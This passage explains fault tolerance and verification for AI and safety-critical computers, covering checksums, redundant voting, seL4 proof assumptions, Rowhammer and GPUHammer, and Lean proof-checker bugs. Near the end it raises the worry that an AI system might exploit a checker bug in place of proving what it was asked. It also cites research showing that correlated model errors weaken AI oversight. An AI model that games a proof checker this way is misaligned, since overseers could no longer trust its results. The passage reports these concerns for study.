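To keep false alarms to at most one per million multiplications, Khosla extrapolated the check's tolerance from rounding differences measured in 20,000 fault-free multiplications on an NVIDIA T4 GPU. He then flipped bits in the finished results. The check caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits, short of the 90% target he had published beforehand. It caught 78% of flips in the sign bit, 5% of those in the upper fraction bits, and none of the 600 cases with flips in the lowest fraction bits, where flips do little harm.

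Gao and colleagues found that errors were harder to detect in larger matrices, while Khosla's detection rate hardly changed as K rose from 512 to 8,192. The tolerances probably explain much of the difference. Khosla measured a new tolerance for each value of K, whereas Gao's became looser as the matrices grew, from 48 times the actual rounding difference for small bfloat16 matrices to 158 times for large ones.

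Both could probably catch smaller errors by checking earlier. GPUs usually add up the products in a 32-bit format and round to 16 bits only at the end. Gao and colleagues estimate that a check before this rounding could use a tolerance about 1,000 times tighter, although developers would have to change the multiplication program itself.

Self-checking arithmetic has had less encouraging results on defective machines. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, checked every matrix multiplication by learned weights on 15 faulty machines. In 32-bit arithmetic, the check raised frequent alarms on only one of them, and in bfloat16 it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

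Ma and colleagues suggest that the faults may have been in other circuits or that the errors may have been too small to exceed the tolerance. The checks also left the accelerators less busy, which may have made the faults rarer. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it is stronger evidence than the injection tests because the faults were real.

Attention is harder to check because softmax comes between its matrix multiplications. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) describes a single checksum for a whole attention layer. In 10,000 simulated runs with one fault each, the checksum detected most of the faults but sometimes flagged a correct output. *ATTNChecker* (Liang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system for training, focuses on infinite, undefined and nearly infinite values. These can ruin a training run, but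 infinite and undefined values were rare in Tung and colleagues' simulation.

Repeating a calculation avoids the rounding problem, because the same operations in the same order should give identical bits. Xia and colleagues' program repeats only the calculation of queries and keys, reduces each set of results to a 128-bit fingerprint, and compares the fingerprints. Half of the fingerprint depends on each number's position as well as its value, so two errors are less likely to cancel out. A permanent defect could still go undetected if it corrupts both calculations in the same way.

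### What a code can promise

Engineers can calculate how much a code reduces the rate of a known type of random fault. Suppose a 32-gigabyte memory has about 4 billion protected words and one bit flip per 1,000 hours, or a million FIT, and the hardware checks and repairs every word once a day. SECDED then fails to repair a word only if two of its bits flip between checks. If flips are independent, this happens at a rate of about 0.000003 FIT, and the hardware still detects the error.

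This tiny figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that bit errors are independent. If one fault in a hundred damages several bits of the same word, the rate of errors that SECDED cannot repair is 10,000 FIT, about three billion times higher. Kim and colleagues report that such multi-bit errors are becoming more common, so engineers need to know the pattern of faults before they choose a code. The calculation also fails if an attacker causes the bit flips, for example through Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours.

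For arithmetic, engineers have much less data for estimating how many errors go undetected. Meta's Llama 3 training run had at least 280 silent corruptions per billion GPU-hours (280 FIT). If checksums caught 76% of them, at least 67 FIT would remain. However, Khosla measured the 76% rate only for bit flips deliberately injected into exponent bits, and checksums did much worse on the defective machines Ma studied.

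Codes do not protect against design faults. If a programmer confuses miles with kilometres, ECC preserves the wrong speed. Khosla found a design fault in his own analysis program. When a bit flip made the difference between the sums infinite or undefined, the comparison with the tolerance was false, so the program counted some of the largest errors as undetected. Checksums cannot reveal a badly trained network either, because the row and column sums still match when its weights make it miss a pedestrian.

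## Redundant computers, voting, and the faults they share

Memory codes protect stored data with modest overhead, but no method with similarly low overhead covers everything a processor does with the data. Engineers of safety-critical systems therefore often run the whole calculation on several computers and compare the results. This redundancy works very well against random faults, as long as the computers don't all fail for the same reason.

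### Two votes out of three

Von Neumann's 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed that a reliable machine can be built from unreliable parts. His basic idea was to give the same input to three identical machines and accept the majority answer.

Suppose each machine works with probability R, and the machines fail independently. The chance that all three work is R³. The chance that exactly two work is 3R²(1 − R), because any of the three can be the one that fails. The majority is therefore right with probability

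R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

If R is 0.99, the result is 0.9997, so voting cuts the chance of failure from 1% to about 0.03%. If R is 0.5, voting changes nothing. Below 0.5, voting makes failure more likely, because the broken machines usually outvote the working ones. If R is 0.4, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

R also falls as machines age. At a constant failure rate, it drops to 0.5 after about 69% of the mean time to failure, and from then on a single machine is better. On average, a three-machine system fails a sixth sooner than a single machine. Triple redundancy therefore suits short missions, such as a flight, and systems that are repaired promptly. If one machine has failed unnoticed and always votes wrongly, both others must be right, and the chance of failure rises to about 2%, twice that of a single machine.

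The voter can fail too. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε, and each machine fails with probability q, the chance of a wrong result becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³).

If three computers vote by majority, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, and the voter has a 0.1% chance of failing, the whole system has about a 0.13% chance of failing. The voter causes most of these failures, so engineers keep voters very simple.

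Von Neumann wanted to build entire computers from unreliable parts, including the voters. He found that repeated voting could not keep errors under control if each part failed more than one time in six. His full construction needed parts that failed less than 0.73% of the time, and it tripled the number of parts with every step in the calculation, so he called it impractical. His alternative was to carry each signal on a large bundle of wires and treat it as a 1 if nearly all the wires carried a 1. Extra stages brought the wires in each bundle closer to agreement. With enough wires, the chance of a wrong result could be as small as the designer wanted.

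### What a shared cause does to the numbers

All of this assumes independent faults. Von Neumann made that assumption for simplicity but acknowledged that dependent faults were more realistic. Three computers may share a power supply, a clock or a cooling fan. *How Often Will Random Faults Kill Someone?* (2014) describes a failure in its author's car, which had two hydraulic brake circuits. A crack in the brake fluid reservoir disabled both, and the author had to stop with the parking brake.

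Suppose that 5% of a computer's failures come from a cause that affects every copy at once. If each computer has a 1% chance of failing, the shared cause accounts for 0.05%, and voting does not reduce it. The other 0.95% comes from independent failures, and voting reduces it to about 0.027%. The total is about 0.08%, nearly two-thirds of it from the shared cause.

| Computers | Chance of failure, all faults independent | Chance of failure, 5% of faults shared |
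|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.030% | 0.077% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.051% |

Adding two more computers makes the system thirty times better if the computers fail independently, but improves the realistic system, whose computers share some faults, by only a third. An engineer who already has three computers would usually do better to look for the faults they share than to add more computers.

### Pairs that check each other

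Three computers are expensive, so many car chips use two. Jones describes dual-core lockstep, in which two cores run the same program and a checker compares their results every clock cycle. Some designs run the second core a couple of cycles behind the first, so that a voltage dip disturbs them at different points in the program.

When the results differ, the checker can detect that one core is wrong but not which one. The computer can then restart or shut down, and a car may be able to stop safely. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its designers use several pairs. If the results within one pair differ, that pair switches itself off and another takes over.

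Two cores on one chip share circuits, so a single fault can affect both. *Safety Requires No Single Points of Failure* (2014), a post on the same blog as the essay with the brake example, cites the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who warned that designers cannot eliminate correlated failures of two subsystems on the same piece of silicon. Lockstep handles a flipped bit in one core well, but a second chip protects better against damage to the shared circuits.

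### Computers that send conflicting messages

A majority vote is simple when every voter receives the same answers, but computers on a network may receive different ones. A worn transmitter can produce a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. Lamport, Shostak and Pease named this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982, after an imaginary army in which some generals are traitors.

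Three computers are too few to guarantee that the working ones agree when one is faulty. Suppose computer A reads a sensor and tells B and C whether to brake. B receives "brake" from A, but C reports that A told it not to brake. Either A sent conflicting messages or C is passing on a false one, and B cannot tell which. B therefore has to follow A in case C is faulty. By the same reasoning, C has to follow A when B's report contradicts A's message. If A is faulty and tells B to brake but tells C not to, B brakes and C doesn't.

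A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. If A sends "brake" to B and C but "don't brake" to D, then B, C and D exchange the messages they received. Each then has two votes for braking and one against, so all three brake. If A works and D is faulty, B and C each have two true reports and a false one from D, so they still agree.

Tolerating f faulty computers generally requires 3f + 1 computers in total, which is four for one fault and seven for two. An ordinary majority vote, in which every computer sees the same answers, needs only 2f + 1, which is three for one fault and five for two. Digital signatures also lower the number, because they prevent a faulty computer from misreporting what another sent.

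### Ariane 5

Copies of one program share all of its design faults. The standard example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The rocket had two units with identical hardware and software for measuring its motion, one active and one on standby.

According to the official inquiry board, the standby unit shut down because a number related to horizontal velocity was too large for its program to convert into a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. The active unit failed the same way about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The rocket swung its nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

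The code came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed much more slowly, and the calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The board also criticised the decision to shut down a unit after such an error. It traced this decision to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup makes sense.

### Separately written programs

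An obvious remedy is to have several teams write the program independently and then put the programs' outputs to a vote. Engineers have called this N-version programming since the late 1970s. Its supporters hoped that different teams would make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

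But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed together. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that some programmers had made the same logical error, while others had made quite different errors that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Keeping the teams apart doesn't prevent either kind of shared failure, because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

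Majority voting reduced failures considerably, so the results do not support the common claim that the experiment proved N-version programming doesn't work. The average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three, with a majority vote, failed on about 37, which is 19 times better. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about one input in a million. The usual formula therefore overestimated the benefit of voting by a factor of more than thirty.

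Supporters of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avižienis, one of its pioneers, argued that the experiment's development process was less rigorous than the method requires. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of their critics of describing their work inaccurately. They had originally concluded only that the failures were not independent for this particular problem, so reliability calculations had to allow for dependent errors. A better process might well reduce the overlap in failures. But anyone who multiplies the failure rates of two programs needs evidence that the overlap is close to zero, and the experiment shows that having separate authors is not enough evidence of that.

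Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that redundant programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. The necessary tests would take as long as those for a single program.

The old objection to N-version programming was its cost, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Whether this helps depends on how much the programs differ, and three versions from one model are likely to be more alike than three written by programmers who don't know each other.

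### How airliners mix their computers

Aircraft manufacturers vary the hardware and software in redundant computers, but do not rely on calculations that assume the versions fail independently. Boeing's 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processors of different makes. Boeing originally planned to have separate teams write the software as well, but gave this up and used three different compilers on the same source code. These differences protect against errors in a processor design or a compiler, but not against errors in the shared source code or its requirements.

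The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) that control pitch and roll, and three computers of a different type that can take over from them. The two types came from different manufacturers and use different processors. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel with separately written software. If the channels disagree, the computer disconnects and another takes over. One team's misunderstanding of a requirement is therefore unlikely to affect every computer, but an error in the requirement itself could.

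### The A320 action of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reposted as *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), puts the loss of altitude at only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, BEA. The French investigators thought it probably happened while one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from the other.

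Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to its instructions to airlines, *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), the weakness affected only one type of computer, the ELAC B, and only when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same hardware was not vulnerable, and neither was any version for the newer ELAC E.

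Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. On many aircraft, mechanics could load it into the existing computers, which Airbus estimated would take three hours. On others, they had to replace both ELACs with units that already contained the older software. According to industry sources in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025), about two-thirds of the affected jets needed only a relatively brief grounding. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and Airbus reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed the change.

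Radiation remains an unproven explanation. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which made the change compulsory in Europe, lists an ELAC malfunction as a possible factor but does not mention radiation. Visual Approach's *A320 groundings* (2025), a newsletter from an aviation analysis firm, found that solar particle activity had been unusually low on the day of the flight. The analysts, who said they were not astrophysicists, also knew of no similar incident caused by a strong solar storm on 12 November.

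A bit flip is still possible when the sun is quiet, because cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive all the time. Asianet Newsable quotes a radiation researcher, Dyer, who argues for cosmic rays as the cause. With no solar storm, they seem the more plausible of the two causes.

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains how software can protect against a hardware fault. When he worked on the landing gear software for the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the program could restore it from the others. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function with neither such copies nor a cross-check by another channel, which would explain why the same hardware was safe with the older program. The investigation was still open when he wrote.

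If he is right, the flipped bit was a random fault of a kind engineers expect at cruising altitude, and the missing protection was a design fault in every aircraft with L104. Going back to L103+ did not reduce the number of particle strikes. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency rule in July. It still bans L104 on the affected aircraft but allows later ELACs as well as L103+.

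### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Measurements of language models suggest that neural networks from different companies are less varied than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

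Identical wrong answers are the most dangerous errors in a voting system. If three models give three different answers, the voter can at least raise an alarm, but if two give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote. Models with the same architecture or from the same company had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

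Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity accounts for how often two accurate models will agree because both are right. Even so, the mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Part of this may come from the tests, because if the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will "fail" it in the same way. Similar training data are probably another reason. In either case, an engineer can't assume that voting will be more reliable with better models.

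These results concern text, and a pedestrian detector is a different kind of network, but older evidence on images is similar. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2020 that image classifiers with quite different architectures made errors on the same pictures far more often than chance would predict.

### One network on two driving computers

The simplest redundant driving computer runs the same network twice. Tesla presented such a design in 2019, with two identical chips that each computed a plan for the car and compared it with the other's. The comparison can reveal a broken chip or a flipped bit, but if the network fails to detect a pedestrian, it fails on both chips and their plans still match.

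Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, separates the sensors instead. One subsystem uses only cameras, while the other uses radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Each has to be able to guide the car alone. Mobileye has argued that this greatly reduces the testing required. If the combined system may miss an obstacle only once in a billion hours, each subsystem has to be tested for only about 32,000 hours, roughly the square root of a billion.

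The square root is valid only if the two subsystems miss obstacles independently. If 5% of the misses are shared, both subsystems will miss the same obstacle about once in 630,000 hours, some 1,600 times as often as the target allows. Different sensors are a better reason to expect independence than different programmers, since darkness impairs a camera but not a radar. Still, a person lying on the road or half hidden behind a parked van is hard for all of them to detect. The rule for combining the results also causes unnecessary braking, because a car that brakes when either subsystem detects an obstacle will brake for the false alarms of both.

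Another approach pairs the network with a different kind of program. Nvidia's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a network that plans the car's path in parallel with a conventionally engineered safety system. Such a system can reject a path that leads into a known obstacle. It cannot protect a pedestrian the car has not detected, so its value depends largely on whether it has its own means of detecting obstacles.

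The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a second system of this sort, the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into it. Uber disabled that system whenever its own computer was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

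## What a correctness proof assumes about the machine

Voting among identical computers cannot remove a design fault, because every copy contains it. A correctness proof can rule out such faults in a program if the specification is right and the machine works as described. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces such proofs to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct. Turing presented his proof at a conference in Cambridge in 1949.

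### The form of the theorem

A correctness theorem connects a program, a specification and a machine model, which describes what each instruction does to the computer's memory. It has the form:

In every execution that the machine model allows, the program meets its specification.

Suppose a braking program stores the brake pressure as a percentage, x. It starts with x = 0 and adds 1 only if x is below 100. The specification requires that x never exceed 100. The condition x ≤ 100 is true at the start. If it is true before a step, it is true afterwards, because the program never adds 1 to a value of 100. It is therefore true after any number of steps. This argument is a proof by induction, and a condition that every step preserves is called an invariant. The proof covers every possible execution, which testing cannot do.

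Suppose a particle strikes the memory while x is 50 and flips the bit worth 64, so x becomes 114. The model contains no step from 50 to 114, so the theorem does not cover this execution. The theorem is still true, but the brake pressure is out of range, and the program has no instruction to correct it.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so a mistake in it can affect everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code follow a precise specification of the kernel's behavior. Around 80% of the properties they proved were about preserving invariants.

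The proof works by refinement, which connects a simple description of a system to a more detailed one. The top layer is the specification, which describes the effect of each request a program can make to the kernel. A more detailed design comes next, followed by the C code. For each pair of layers, the proof shows that the lower one can do only what the upper one allows. Anyone checking whether the kernel can enter some dangerous state can therefore usually study the specification instead of the code.

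The developers have since proved that, on some types of processor, the compiled machine instructions match the C code. They have also proved that the kernel prevents a program from changing another program's data, blocking its access to resources or reading its secrets without permission. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, engineers can therefore run large unproved programs next to a small trusted one. In a driving computer, for example, a fault in the neural network's program could not overwrite the braking program's memory, as long as the proof's assumptions hold and the engineers have set up the permissions correctly.

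Code can follow its specification and still be unsafe or insecure. *Provable Security*, by Klein, Murray and colleagues, describes two real violations that the team found when it compared seL4's specification with standard rules for access control. One of them let a program turn read-only access to a task into permission to change it. The code did exactly what the specification required, so the original proof could not reveal either problem.

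### What the seL4 proof assumes

In 2009 the seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, hand-written assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were all correct. It no longer assumes this of the compiler on processors where an automatic tool checks the compiler's output. The table lists the remaining assumptions from seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, with an invented example of how each could fail.

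| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm processors) | The kernel restores the wrong value when it returns to a program |
| The boot code is correct (about 1,200 lines) | The kernel starts with a wrong map of the memory |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The processor uses an address that is out of date |
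| The developers listed every condition for the kernel's own use of virtual memory | A condition that nobody thought of turns out to be false |
| Devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory | A network card writes incoming data over the kernel's tables |
| The hardware works as the model describes | A bit flips, or the chip has a design fault |
| The model includes every way in which information can leak | A program works out a secret from how long an operation takes |

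The last assumption matters only for the proof that programs cannot read each other's secrets. The developers' model does not include timing, so they know this assumption is false.

The assumption about devices is especially relevant to AI because AI accelerators usually receive their weights and camera images through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. The software that controls such a device could make it overwrite the kernel, so that software also needs a proof. Some computers have a circuit called an IOMMU that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. Engineers can then trust less of the device software, but they have to trust the IOMMU and its settings.

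The proofs also cover only particular configurations of the kernel. seL4's overview of the proofs mentions defects in unverified configurations, including the multicore one. Driving computers normally have many cores, so an engineer can't assume that a proof covers the version in the car.

### Fetzer's objection

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verification confuses algorithms with running programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove facts about it by deduction. A running program causes physical events, such as a voltage that opens a valve. To predict from a theorem what the valve will do, an engineer has to assume that the machine behaves like the model. Because this assumption is a claim about the physical world, observation can support it but cannot prove it, and the prediction can be no more certain than the assumption.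 Fetzer concluded that program verification as a completely reliable method "is not even a theoretical possibility".

*Editorial Process Verification*, an unusually angry letter to the journal that had published the article, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field, whose purpose had never been to give an absolute guarantee. Fetzer later insisted in an online discussion that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The two sides therefore disagreed less about logic than about what verification's supporters had promised.

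Fetzer was right that a proof about a program cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave. seL4's developers accept this, and note in their list of assumptions that the proof's predictions do not apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory. The same objection applies to every calculation about a bridge, but people don't take it as a reason to stop calculating. A proof rules out failures caused by the program departing from its specification. Writing one also forces people to state most of their assumptions, so others know where to look for the remaining causes of failure.

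The record of seL4 supports this view. Its developers report no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including mistakes in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. These figures come from the project itself, and a mistake in the specification does not count as a functional defect. Even so, defects appeared only in the unverified parts, although the same developers worked on both kinds of code in the same product.

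The overview also cites a 2011 study that tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, and found no case where the version then under development generated wrong code. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

### A bound on the chance of failure

Fetzer's objection can be turned into a formula. If the specification, the model and the checker are right, and the machine stays within its model, the theorem guarantees that the program meets its specification. A failure therefore requires at least one of these conditions to be false, so

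chance of failure ≤ chance that the specification, model or checker is wrong + chance that the machine leaves its model with a harmful effect.

The first term of the bound covers design faults, including any in the chip that the model omits, and the second covers random faults. The bound holds even if the two kinds of fault tend to occur together, because adding their probabilities can overstate the chance that either occurs but never understate it.

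Suppose a flight computer has 1,000 FIT of faults that its hardware does not detect, and a tenth of them have a harmful effect. The second term is then 100 FIT, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is a hundred times the usual aviation target of 10⁻⁹ even if the proof is perfect. To meet the target, engineers must stop at least 99% of the harmful errors, for example with error-correcting codes or a second processor that checks the first.

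The first term is harder to quantify because it is a degree of belief, not a rate. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure that the specification, model and checker are right. Even if they are wrong, the system may fail only rarely. If it has run for 3,000 hours without failing, they can claim with 95% confidence that it fails no more than once per 1,000 hours. Multiplying this rate by the 1% doubt gives roughly 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the hardware term.

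By the same reasoning, bringing the first term down to the aviation target would take about 30 million hours of failure-free testing with the proof and 3 billion without it. A proof that deserves 99% confidence therefore cuts the required testing a hundredfold, but the remaining test would still occupy one machine for about 3,400 years. Engineers who want to claim such low rates need good reasons to have much less than 1% doubt, and those reasons have to come mainly from examining the specification and the model.

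### "Possibly perfect" software

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to use modest confidence in a proof. Their 2012 paper *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* considers a reactor protection system with two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. Channel A is complex and has some chance of failing each time it has to act. Channel B is "possibly perfect", which means it is simple enough that it may contain no faults, and a proof is one reason to believe it has none.

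Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two programs, because inputs that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different probability for B, the chance that it is imperfect. Whether B contains a fault does not depend on which input arrives today. For given values of the two probabilities, then, a failure of A is no evidence about whether B is perfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

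chance of failure ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect).

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. This bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The two numbers are still estimates, and the same mistake may make both too low, for example if both teams worked from a requirement that leaves out a dangerous situation. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding the chance of a shared mistake. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the total becomes 11 in 100,000, and 10 of those 11 come from the shared mistake.

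Perfection means only the absence of design faults, so hardware faults in channel B must be counted separately. If B's computer is not working on one demand in 1,000, independently of A, the second factor rises only from 1% to about 1.1%. Hardware faults therefore matter much less here than in a single proved computer that has to work all the time.

A car could combine a neural network with a small program that has been proved correct and that stops the car when an obstacle is too close. The formula would apply only to dangers that the program can detect without the network's help.

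### Memory that changes by itself

Almost every machine model assumes that a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it. Cosmic rays violate this assumption at random, but a program can also violate it through ordinary reads. Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows. Reading from one row often enough in a short time can disturb neighbouring rows, draining their charge and flipping some of their bits, which is called the Rowhammer effect. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

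Rowhammer undermines the kind of guarantee that seL4's theorem provides, that one program cannot change another's memory without permission. Even if the kernel enforces permissions flawlessly, Rowhammer can flip bits in the memory chip, where the permissions have no effect. In 2015, security researchers at Google used Rowhammer to let an ordinary program take control of a computer.

Rowhammer also affects the memory of AI accelerators. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. Flipping one bit in the exponent of a single weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on the memory's error-correcting code, which slows the GPU somewhat and reduces its usable memory.

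A rate in FIT is of little use against a deliberate attack, because the attacker chooses when the flips happen and can aim for harmful ones. In the bound, Rowhammer counts as a mistake in the model unless the hardware prevents it. An engineer could add it to the model by allowing neighbouring bits to change, but most useful theorems about programs would then be false, so in practice the hardware has to make the simpler model true.

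### Information that leaks through timing

Researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of weaknesses in most modern processors, in January 2018. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded instructions may have loaded data into the cache, which makes later access to that data faster. By measuring these differences in access time, a program can work out values that it has no permission to read.

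A typical machine model describes a processor that carries out one instruction after another. Under a Spectre attack, every register and memory cell still ends up with the value the model predicts, so a proof that a program calculates correctly remains valid. A proof that secrets do not leak also remains true of the model, but the attack leaks them through a channel that the model omits.

Klein, Murray and colleagues recognised this limit years before Spectre. They saw no good formal way to handle timing in real systems, and wrote that proofs about information flow would need much more detailed machine models than proofs of functional correctness. They expected engineers to keep relying on traditional methods for whatever the models left out. The detail a machine model needs therefore depends on the property being proved. A proof about a braking program can use a model without caches if it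 covers only the program's results, but not if it has to show that the brakes respond within a tenth of a second.

### Rounding errors in neural-network verifiers

Neural-network verifiers are designed to prove, for instance, that no small change to an image will alter the network's classification. Some of these proofs failed because several verifiers modeled arithmetic as exact, using real numbers, whereas computers round their results.

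In exact arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 1 regardless of the order of operations. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged and the answer is 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. A GPU may add thousands of products in a different order from the verifier, and the resulting rounding differences can change a network's decision when two scores are nearly equal.

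Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's results in practice. They tested a verifier that was supposed to find every counterexample. Starting from images it had barely accepted as safe, they found small changes that altered the network's answer, even though the verifier had ruled them out. They also constructed networks that made another type of verifier give wrong results.

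The error was in the proof's model of the hardware, since each chip rounded as its designers intended. Verifiers can allow for rounding by calculating with ranges wide enough to include every possible result, but the wider ranges make some true statements impossible to prove. The proof also has to cover the number format and the order of operations used in the product. If a carmaker proves a property of a network in 32-bit arithmetic and then installs an 8-bit version, the proof doesn't apply to the installed version.

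### Errors in the proof checker

People cannot reliably check a proof with hundreds of thousands of steps, so they use a program. To limit how much has to be trusted, developers split a proof system into a large part that helps people construct proofs and a small checker that accepts or rejects every step. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, which is built this way. The proof linking the C code to the machine instructions also relies on two automatic tools, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the team considers less trustworthy. The team thinks an error in the proof checking is unlikely, and advises anyone who is worried to examine the assumptions about the machine instead.

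On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean, a widely used proof system, accepted it. The conjecture claims that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1. The disproof was invalid. It exploited a missing check in Lean's official checker, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Three days later, another researcher reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anyone could have derived any statement. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

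Lean users can run a second checker called nanoda, written independently in another programming language. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of a different bug that its developers had just fixed. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a third checker, which shared the official checker's bug because its author had copied the design of the relevant part. Engineers found the same limits when they took votes among the outputs of separately written programs. Independent checkers help a great deal, but copying a design causes checkers to fail together, and a proof built to deceive can exploit a different bug in each checker.

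*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) attributes a brief surge in such discoveries to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug in the checker instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen one do so without being told to. The Lean reference manual is more cautious and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones.

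The developers responded by proving a checker correct. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one called con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, together with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that a standard form of set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof eliminates programming mistakes in the checker itself but not in the compiler and supporting software that turn it into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a second language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same method. The official checker verified the proof about con-leche, so the argument is partly circular. But for this to matter, a bug would have to make the official checker accept that particular false proof, which is much less likely than a bug somewhere in its code.

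### The 17-million-line proof

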